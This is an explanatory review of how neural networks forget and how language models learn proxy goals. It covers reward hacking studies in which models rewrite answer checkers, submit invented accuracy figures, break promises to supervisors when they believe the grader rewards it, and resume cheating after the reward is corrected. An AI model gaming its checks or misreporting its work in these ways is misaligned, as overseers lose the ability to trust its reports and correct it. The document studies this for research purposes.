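Luo and colleagues also restored the full set of rules at various points in fine-tuning, and counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of the network's choices. When they did this after the output had changed but before the representations had, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. The advantage shrank with longer fine-tuning. By the end, only the top level was still quicker to relearn than to learn from scratch, and the other three took longer. These results come from a single network.

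The results for the lowest level show that savings tests can mislead. Relearning this level took longer than learning it from scratch at every starting point, even where the probe found its representation intact, because the network first had to undo the suppression. Relearning speed alone would have suggested erasure. Inhibition poses the same problem for the experiments on mice, but here the researchers could look inside the network and see that the information was still there.

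A similar sequence occurred when the researchers trained a transformer with 34 million weights on ordinary English and French text, then continued with English alone. French almost vanished from its output well before step 100. Until about step 100, though, the network's representations still distinguished real French sentences from shuffled ones, and a French passage helped it predict the following text as much as an English one did. Both abilities then declined.

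When French returned to the training data after 100 steps of English, the network regained it almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more of English, it needed nearly as much training as a network that had only ever learned English, which is a fairer comparison than an untrained network because knowing English helps with French. The network had also become almost unable to use a French passage for prediction, so the result is close to erasure on two separate measures. Few animal experiments offer such direct evidence of erasure.

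The pattern held when French was the language that stayed, and when Turkish replaced French. It was less reliable in larger models. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single code formatting style, the two phases separated clearly only in some cases.

### Facts that disappear and come back

In those experiments, the new data repeatedly included situations where the deleted rules or the French sentences had once been possible, but always showed something else. A network can also fail to recall facts that the new data never mention. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on biographies of 4,000 fictitious people, with six facts about each, such as birthplace and employer. They randomly split the possible answers to each question into two halves. The 2,000 people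 in group A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B from the second. The researchers then trained the network only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

Recall of group A's facts fell to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. Recall of group B's facts hardly changed at first. In a transformer with the feedforward layers that most language models have, recall of group A fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% and later declined to 75%. Nobody from group A appeared in the data during this time, so the networks must have kept the information they later recalled, as with the recovery effects in animals.

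They explain the result with a simpler network that links keys to answers. A key stands for a person together with a question, and all keys have something in common because the questions resemble one another:

key = √α × (shared part) + √(1 − α) × (part unique to the fact)

Here α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the keys have in common. The network converts the key into a hidden state, a list of numbers from which its last layer computes the answer.

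The collapse begins because correcting one fact also moves the hidden states of all the others, in proportion to how much their keys overlap, which is about α. At the start, the corrections for the new people have one thing in common, which is that they all favour answers from group B's half. The old hidden states therefore all move in the same direction:

change in an old hidden state ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

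The part of the correction specific to one new fact affects that fact's hidden state with a weight of only one divided by the number of new facts. In the simple network, with 128 new facts and α at 0.5, the shared part of the correction has 64 times that weight. The network therefore learns which half the answers come from long before it learns who has which answer.

This shift hides group A's answers without changing the order of the cities within each half. Suppose that for a person born in Lyon, the network gives Lyon a score of 10, the other cities in Lyon's half at most 7, and the highest-scoring city in the other half 4. If the shift adds 8 to every city in the other half, that city now scores 12 and becomes the network's answer, but Lyon still scores highest in its own half. Palit and colleagues found this pattern in the transformer. At the lowest point of the collapse, it recalled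 12% of group A's facts but still ranked the correct answer first within the correct half for 86% of the group's facts.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which transformers rescale each hidden state to a fixed length. As the shared part grows, the part specific to a fact therefore shrinks. If the specific part has length 1 and the shared part has length s at a right angle to it, rescaling to a total length of 1 gives the specific part a length of 1/√(1 + s²). This length is 1 when s is 0 and 0.45 when s is 2.

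Early in training, the new people's specific parts still point to wrong answers, so shrinking them reduces the error and the shift grows. Once the network has learned the new people's individual answers, the shift interferes with those answers, and further training reduces it. The old hidden states move back along with the new ones, and the network gives group A's answers again. Without normalisation, growth in the shared part doesn't shrink the specific part, so nothing causes training to reverse the shift. Recall never recovered in the simple network when normalisation was absent.

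New facts whose keys happen to resemble an old fact's key also cause small changes specific to that old fact. Nothing reverses these changes, and they cause the slow decline. When the simple network gets an old fact from group A wrong, it gives the answer to the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

### Testing the shared shift

If the shift causes the collapse, subtracting it should restore the old facts. In the transformer, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores for each type of question, and the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. When they kept only the average change, recall collapsed and then recovered. When the new people's answers came from both halves, so that their errors had little in common, recall fell slowly and steadily without collapsing.

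The recovery resembles spontaneous recovery in animals, but time alone does not produce it. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point in recall of the old facts from step 34 to step 100, but the network had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. In the simple network, rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised recall of the others from 17% to 50% at the low point, but only from 54% to 62% at the end. This suggests that rehearsal brought back unrehearsed associations in the 1980s partly because it can undo a shift that all of them share. It does much less to repair damage specific to each one.

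The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights that had learned from real text. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled before the new training. They then trained it on one of two sets of new facts. The first covered invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and the second covered real products and their manufacturers. They also tried removing the largest direction of change from each weight matrix.

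| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after removing the largest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

The removed direction made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change, whereas undoing all of training would trivially restore the old model. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% for the invented people at step 400. But the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the point in training when it knew equally few new ones, so the edit did more than rewind training. The unaided recovery is still better evidence that facts survived, because the researchers supplied nothing from the old model in that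 case.

With real products, the old facts did not recover without the edit. Palit and colleagues suggest this is because the kind of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. But the two sets of facts differ in other ways, and the team tested no other pretrained model. If the explanation is right, a shift that helps a network generalise across new facts can also keep old ones hidden.

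### Traces of a lost language

People adopted abroad as young children often have no conscious memory of their first language, yet Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. The usual explanation is a critical period, a stage of brain development in which experience has lasting effects. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lost but not erased* whether a speech-recognition network, which has no such stage, would show the same effect.

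Researchers trained networks with 109 million weights on one language, then switched abruptly to another and never returned to the first. They used about 1,000 hours of speech each in English, French and German. They kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up because reducing it towards the end of training, as is common, could preserve early learning.

In networks that switched from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates, about the same as when the audio was scrambled. Their French ended up as good as that of networks trained only on French, at 93.6% against 93.7%. To measure German accuracy after the switch, the researchers connected the network's current encoder, which processes sound, to a copy of the decoder from before the switch, which turns the encoder's output into text. The German score could therefore have fallen because the two parts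 no longer matched, even if the encoder still held the information.

Relearning avoids that problem because the whole network can adapt. When training on German resumed, these networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had switched from English to French, so most of the advantage came from having learned German rather than just any other language first.

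The trace was mainly in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, which process sound before the network clearly separates it into phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language. A probe could identify German phonemes more accurately from these layers than from the same layers in French-only networks, and this advantage shrank in later layers. When the researchers swapped groups of layers between the two kinds of network, swapping the first four reduced the relearning advantage most.

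The internal similarities are weaker evidence than the relearning result. The networks' early layers resembled those of German-only networks more than chance would predict, but the early layers of networks that had started with English did too, and the margins of error overlapped. Longer early training also did not reliably leave a stronger trace. In three of the four language switches the researchers compared, the trace peaked when the first phase lasted about 5,000 to 6,700 updates and was slightly weaker after 8,400.

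Plantinga and colleagues think that the early layers change little because all the later layers depend on them. That may explain why some of the advantage survived here while it almost vanished in the English-French experiment. German and French speech share many acoustic features, so training on French would keep using much of what the early layers had learned from German. The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies used different kinds of network and data. The 14% saving is also small, since the network had to relearn most of the German.

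### Networks that become slow to learn

Slow relearning suggests erasure only if the learner can still learn other things at a normal speed. After long training, a network can become less able to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on old material gets worse.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, over a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse. Performance also declined in reinforcement learning, where a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO,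 an algorithm that companies also use to train language models from human feedback. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, and after the first change the robot did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance collapsed after about three million steps, and by 20 million it failed in every attempt.

Larger networks keep their plasticity, or ability to learn new things, for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding the table that encodes words, on eight languages in rotation. At intervals they took a copy and measured how efficiently it learned Vietnamese. Training on other languages at first helped the larger models, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese less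 well. The decline was small and sometimes hard to separate from differences between the languages. Doubling a model's size delayed the start of the decline by a factor of about 1.8, and by extrapolation a model with a billion weights would reach it after about 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The three smallest models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

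*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually, and that blending one task into the next can reduce the loss even where the real change is abrupt. This only partly parallels gradual extinction in rats, because gradual change here preserves the ability to learn, whereas the rat experiments tested whether an old memory would return.

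It is still unclear why networks lose the ability to learn. *FIRE* (2026) lists several suspected signs, including units that are almost always inactive, less varied internal features and ever larger weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured inactive units and weight size, and neither tracked the decline in every model. In one model with 12 million weights, the ability to learn kept falling although the number of inactive units did not rise. Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss in their experiments by continually resetting a few little-used units, and often reduced it by penalising large weights. Like weight decay, that penalty pulls weights towards zero, which hastened the loss of unused rules in the artificial-language experiments. Small weights may help a network learn new things but also speed up its loss of old ones that it no longer uses.

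A network that has lost plasticity learns slowly, which can mislead an observer in two ways. It may continue its old behaviour after the targets change, which makes the old association look stronger than it is. It may also progress slowly in a relearning test, which makes an intact association look erased. The comparison networks in the speech study had also been through long training, which guards against this second error. Luo and colleagues compared their artificial-language network with an untrained one, so loss of plasticity might account for part of the trained network's slow relearning at the end.

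### Suppression, loss of access and slow erosion

At least three processes can reduce a network's old output, and they differ in what information the new training data contain about the old situation. In suppression, the old situation still occurs in the data but with a different output, so every training step makes the old output less likely. This happens when a network that learned English and French is then trained only on English, because each new sentence could once have been in French. The effect of each step weakens as the old output becomes rare, but more of the same training never reverses it.

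Loss of access can happen when the old situation never occurs during the new training. The training includes no questions about group A, and those answers become inaccessible as a side effect of learning something else. The shift that makes them inaccessible is not specific to any one fact, so removing it restores many facts at once, and the new training sometimes removes it without further intervention. Loss of access is not sharply distinct from suppression, because the shift works by favouring competing answers.

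Slow erosion damages the stored information itself. In the artificial language, it came from random variation between batches, which continues as long as training does. In the biographies, it came from new facts that resembled old ones, and it slowed as the network's errors on the new facts disappeared. A method for deliberately removing a capability would have to cause this kind of damage, since the other two processes leave the capability in place. These forgetting experiments all changed the training examples. Correcting a reward may work differently, because a policy that never tries the alternative gets no signal to change.

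The processes can also combine. In the transformer with feedforward layers, the shared shift left old facts only slightly ahead of competing answers, and small changes specific to each fact then put many of them behind. Neither change alone was enough to cause the collapse. Because the processes run at different speeds, a single test of the output cannot separate them. The English-French network produced hardly any French after either 100 or 100,000 steps of English. After 100 steps, a little training restored its French, but after 100,000 it had to learn the language almost from the beginning.

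## How learners come to pursue a proxy for the intended goal

Trainers can seldom reward the goal itself, so they reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a rating or the number of automatic checks that a program passes. As a result, a learner can pick up behaviour that the trainer never intended. If it scores well on the proxy while failing the goal, it is reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Whether it can unlearn this behaviour depends partly on whether it learned one trick or a broader tendency to produce whatever scores well.

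### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) divided the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

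Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal don't match perfectly, so selecting for the proxy also selects for whatever else raises it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a scoring model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, cooling a thermometer lowers its reading but doesn't reduce the patient's fever.

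In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different aim manipulates the proxy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a prediction program and report its accuracy. The model read the script that would check its work, inferred that the script never ran the program, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file.

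### How much of the goal a proxy buys

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let each attempt have a true quality G and a score P = G + N, where N is independent noise, and let G and N both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected quality of an attempt with score p is then

E(G given P = p) = p × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)) = p / 2

On average, half of a high score is quality and half is luck. The highest-scoring of 100 attempts has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected quality of 1.77, while the attempt with the highest quality has an expected quality of 2.51. Choosing by score therefore loses 29% of the possible gain, but it never does harm, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. The true reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they concluded that this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation.

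The result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if large errors are common enough compared with large differences in quality, the very highest scores are associated with lower quality. For example, suppose the score equals the true quality except for a bug that gives one attempt in 1,000 a score of 100 regardless of its quality.

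| Attempts to choose from | Chance that a bugged score wins | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Moderate selection improves quality, but heavy selection brings it back to the average. A tester who looked at 50 attempts would probably not see the bug.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models in 2022. Developers often train such models on scores from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of the true goal. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised versions of GPT-3 against these smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored the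 results.

They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. The true score R followed one formula when they picked the best of n answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial rise and β the strength of the later decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the true score it reached at a given distance, and had much the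 same effect as stopping training early.

Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early rise. They prove that the gain in true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, and that the number of comparisons behind the proxy sets a second ceiling:

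largest gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. More data raises the second ceiling slowly, by only about 41% when M goes from 1,000 to a million. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score grew roughly as √(log M), although log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in some settings with noisy labels.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues both used a model in place of the human judge. Their curves leave out any gap between what people mark as better and what they want, so real training may go wrong sooner.

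### Animals that follow the signal

Pigeons peck a lit key that signals food, although the food normally comes whether they peck or not. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams changed the arrangement so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. The pigeons kept pecking, even though they could have got every meal by not pecking.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain why a bird keeps pecking at a light when pecking cancels the food that would have followed. Whenever the bird holds back, food follows the light and strengthens the association, which makes the next peck more likely. If the chance of a peck equalled the associative strength V, V would settle at 0.5 and the bird would lose half its food indefinitely. Federico Sanabria and colleagues reported in 2006 that cancelling the food did reduce pecking, although early experiments had suggested that it made almost no difference.

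Individual animals differ in how strongly a signal attracts them. In a common experiment with rats, a lever slides into the cage for a few seconds and then a pellet drops into a cup, whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the cup and wait, while others approach the lever and gnaw it. Allison Ahrens and colleagues found in 2016 that the lever-gnawing rats were slower to stop when the pellets stopped. They were no slower to give up an action that had earned food, which suggests that they persisted because the signal attracted them, not because they were generally reluctant to change.

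A habit can also outlast the value of its reward. Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, made some of them ill after eating the pellets, and then let them press without receiving any. In his 1982 report, rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less after the illness, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Longer training had apparently made the pressing independent of the pellets' value. The effect has been hard to reproduce in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

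In these animals, as in a reward-hacking model, a response can attach to something that used to accompany the reward and can persist despite evidence that it no longer helps. The two cases are only partly alike. Nobody was selecting pigeons for their pecking, so there was no measure for selection to make unreliable.

### Proxy failure as a general claim

Yohan John and colleagues (2023) argue in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that cases of "proxy failure" share one mechanism. They write that whenever a system with a goal rewards or selects others by an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. For example, schools that reward test scores encourage teaching to the test. Drugs of abuse raise dopamine signals that normally accompany useful outcomes. Peahens that choose mates by their tails favour ever more extravagant tails. In *The sterile society*,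 Tan (2026) extends the idea to culture and city planning, and argues that competition over proxies also removes the variety that later adaptation depends on.

The claim's breadth is also its weakness. John and colleagues accept that the failure is often partial, and a pressure toward the proxy predicts little if its strength is unknown. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, considerable optimisation of the proxy improved the true score before further optimisation lowered it. The biological examples are also problematic because evolution has only the goal that a theorist assigns to it, so a burdensome tail counts as a failure only relative to that choice. In a published reply, Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers added cases in which the agent fully understands what someone wants but exploits the wording. These cases differ from the pigeon's and matter for language models, which can often describe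 the goal they are failing to pursue.

### One trick or a tendency to please the grader

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that shows whether a model has learned to solve arithmetic puzzles or only to pass the check on its answers. The model receives a puzzle in one file and a program that checks the answer in another, and it can edit both. Training rewards the model for passing the check, while the researchers separately record whether the arithmetic is right.

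Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then took the others and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the checker, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. These examples were enough to make several of the models start cheating, though one Llama model with 8 billion weights did not. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles, almost always by rewriting the checker. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without examples always changed the puzzle instead. In some models, cheating replaced correct solutions that they had already been producing.

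The two Qwen models had learned different associations from the same reward, so a correction aimed at one trick might not fix the other. Khalifa and colleagues found that trained models also cheated outside the puzzles, on ordinary programming problems, for example by copying expected answers from the visible tests.

More generally still, a model may learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its output) will reward, and then do that. Such a model is hard to tell from one that pursues the intended goal, since both behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, which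 said that the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Comparing the copies' behaviour showed whose preference the model followed. Documents that described only the grader's preference did not work, because models inferred that everyone else shared it.

The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

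| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later model was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence also grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points in response to the grader's supposed preferences, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Practising particular reward hacks seems to strengthen a model's general tendency to follow those preferences.

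Other models may not follow the same course. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting a model to seek reward apply equally to several related motivations. A test that varies the model's beliefs about the grader may not distinguish all of them.

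Which behaviours spread depends on how common they are at the start and how much reward they earn. According to a formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of attempts reinforces a behaviour in proportion to its frequency times its average reward advantage. A trick used in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2 gets the same reinforcement as one used in 10% with an advantage of 0.2. Over 318 training runs, predictions that used both quantities were more accurate than those that used starting frequency alone.

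*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, sets out a related framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. With numbers for these pressures, researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Varied training tasks may also favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 batches cover 100 kinds of task equally, a trick specific to one kind gets 100 batches of practice, while a tendency that carries over fully gets all 10,000. Trainers usually add variety to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, but doing so could encourage these broader strategies.

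### How often recent models cheat

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. The rate of exploits ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning, cheated in 0.6% of runs. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model with a measured rate of 0% could have a true rate of a few per cent.

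The exploit rate also depends as much on the test as on the model. Closing off obvious shortcuts removed 88% of the exploits without reducing legitimate success, and models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite developers' own reports on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence that current models still reward hack. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software.

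### A proxy that stops paying and a proxy that still pays

When a proxy stops being rewarded, the learner can correct itself from its own experience. A pigeon that has learned to expect food after a key lights up gets a negative prediction error on every trial when the food stops coming. A model whose trick now scores zero will drift towards honest attempts if it makes any, though how much of the trick survives is a separate question.

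When a proxy is still rewarded but no longer serves the goal, the learner has no error to correct. For example, a model that rewrites the code that checks its work gets full marks each time, as it predicts. Further training on the same reward maintains this behavior, and ending the training would also preserve it. The learning rule has no term for the goal, so only someone who knows the goal can detect the problem.

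Trainers who correct the reward stop reinforcing a particular trick, but they may not be able to stop reinforcing a tendency to please the grader. If the corrected grader rewards honest work, a model with that tendency will work honestly and be rewarded for it, so the trick disappears while training continues to reinforce the tendency that produced it.

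## What happens to a learned exploit when the reward is corrected

Trainers who find that a model is cheating can correct the reward and continue training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did this with a language model that had learned to fool the tests on programming problems. The cheating almost stopped within 20 training steps. But the model could still explain how the cheats worked, and it soon cheated again when the flawed tests came back.

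### Correcting the tests partway through training

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, received only the text of each problem. Its reward was the share of automatic tests that its program passed. The researchers had left three weaknesses in these tests, so a program could pass by, for example, returning an object that compares as equal to any answer. A complete set of tests, not used in the reward, showed whether the programs worked. An attempt counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

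At first the model mainly got better at programming. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12 as hacking became dominant. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hacking rate of at least 0.25 in two consecutive checks, began at step 164.

They also tested whether the model could explain the exploits, separately from whether it used them. They showed it a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the answers. The knowledge score is the share of hacks for which all three answers were good, and it passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. In its own reasoning about such programs, the model defended 82% as correct at step 40, but by step 200 it acknowledged that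 74% were incorrect.

At step 180 the hacking rate was 0.40 and the knowledge score was 0.74. The researchers then made seven copies of the model and continued training each under a different reward schedule, without telling the copies that anything had changed. For three copies they patched two of the three weaknesses, and for a fourth they patched all three. The fifth received random rewards, and the sixth was graded with the complete tests. The seventh was graded with the complete tests for 80 steps and then with the flawed ones again.

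| Reward after step 180 | Hacking rate | Knowledge score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests, as before | Levels off near 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Complete tests | Falls to 0.06 within 20 steps, then 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.04 to 0.07 | About 0.15, the level of an honest model |

The knowledge score stayed near 0.73 for most of the period with the complete tests. When the flawed tests returned in the seventh copy, sustained hacking resumed after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

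### Whether the fast return is savings

The 22 steps resemble the rapid reacquisition that often follows extinction in animals. But the model was still hacking in 3% of its attempts when the flawed tests returned, and policy-gradient training strengthens a behaviour faster if it is already more common. In a policy with a single adjustable number, where the exploit earns 1 and honest work earns 0, climbing from 3% to 25% takes about a seventh as many updates as climbing from 0.4%. GRPO, the algorithm that Beigi and colleagues used, also divides each reward difference by the spread of rewards in the group. With that division, climbing from 3% takes about a seventh as many updates as climbing from about 0.1%. Such a policy stores only its current probability, so if the untrained model hacked that rarely, the leftover 3% could explain the whole difference in speed.

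That 3% may be left over from the earlier learning, but it would then indicate unfinished extinction, not a hidden association. Some of it may not be hacking, because the definition also covers wrong programs that happen to pass weak tests. The copy given random rewards still scored 4 to 7%, even though its knowledge score fell to the level of an honest model.

Practice at programming may also have made hacking return sooner. In the first run, hacking took over only after the pass rate on the complete tests had peaked, as if the model had first gained what it could from honest work. By the time the flawed tests came back, the model had already regained most of its programming skill, so cheating was the main way left to raise its reward. That alone might have let it skip most of the first 100 steps.

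A good control would be a fresh copy of the original model, trained on the complete tests for the same 260 steps and then on the flawed ones. It would have as much programming practice but no history of exploits. If it also began hacking within about 22 steps, the corrected model would have shown no savings. The researchers could also give the corrected model tests with a new weakness, as the rabbit experiment compared an old cue with a new one. If the model found the new weakness just as quickly, it would have kept a general tendency to look for weaknesses.

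### Habit, skill or belief about the grader

The model almost stopped cheating on these problems under the complete tests, but it could still recognise a cheat. That is not surprising, because it never lost reward for explaining a hack when asked. A programmer who reviews code for weaknesses and never cheats would also get a high knowledge score. Similarly, in Beigi and colleagues' comparison of models, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

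Knowing about an exploit may still make it quicker to learn. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then rewarded the model for passing deliberately wrong tests on 103 programming problems. In nearly every run, the model was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than in runs without the documents. These models had read about hacks but had not practised them in this training. The documents also approved of hacking, so the effect of the knowledge alone is unclear.

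Beigi and colleagues found some evidence in the model's internal activity that the knowledge contributes to the behaviour. They identified directions in that activity that correlated with high knowledge scores. Removing these directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming fell only from 61% to 59%. But it also reduced honest attempts that solved part of a problem, so the directions are not specific to cheating.

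The drop in the knowledge score under random rewards is the closest the experiment came to erasure. Random rewards push the weights in inconsistent directions, similar to the random drift that slowly destroyed unused rules in the artificial-language experiments. General damage to the model could also lower the score, although the score stopped at the honest level instead of falling below it. Restoring the flawed tests for the copy trained with random rewards would show whether the exploit was gone.

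A model might also store a belief about its grader, such as that the tests are weak. In the copies with one remaining weakness, hacking concentrated on that weakness and reached 49 to 61% of attempts after 60 steps. A change of belief would explain this, but so would ordinary reinforcement of whichever trick still earns reward.

A more informative experiment would change what the corrected model is told. If it started cheating as soon as it was told in its prompt that the old tests were back, before earning any reward for cheating, then the skill must have survived the correction and gone unused until the circumstances suited it. If it started only after some cheats had been rewarded, it might have relearned the skill. The invented documents that Højmark and colleagues used to change models' beliefs about graders would suit this experiment.

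### When the correction is incomplete

Few trainers have a complete set of tests to switch to, so they usually patch the exploits they have found, as in the copies where one weakness remained. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to patch a reward model this way. The researchers added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at known exploits to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. A language model trained against the new version still found ways to exploit it. Its reward kept rising, but its results on a separate benchmark rose and then fell.

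An exploit can also return because a model earns too little reward from trying to solve the task properly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models edit the code that tested their programs. In the first 10 steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the rewritten versions too. They then mostly stopped editing the tests and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now in a way that let any program pass. This happened in all five runs of each model.

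The sequence resembles resurgence in animals, the return to an old action when its replacement is no longer rewarded. Two further experiments support the comparison. With easier problems, one of the models got enough reward from honest solutions that it never went back to editing. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models went back to editing sooner. The analogy is imperfect because the early edits had seldom been rewarded and the later ones used a different trick.

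In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained on easier problems also hacked less. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps did not eliminate the difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

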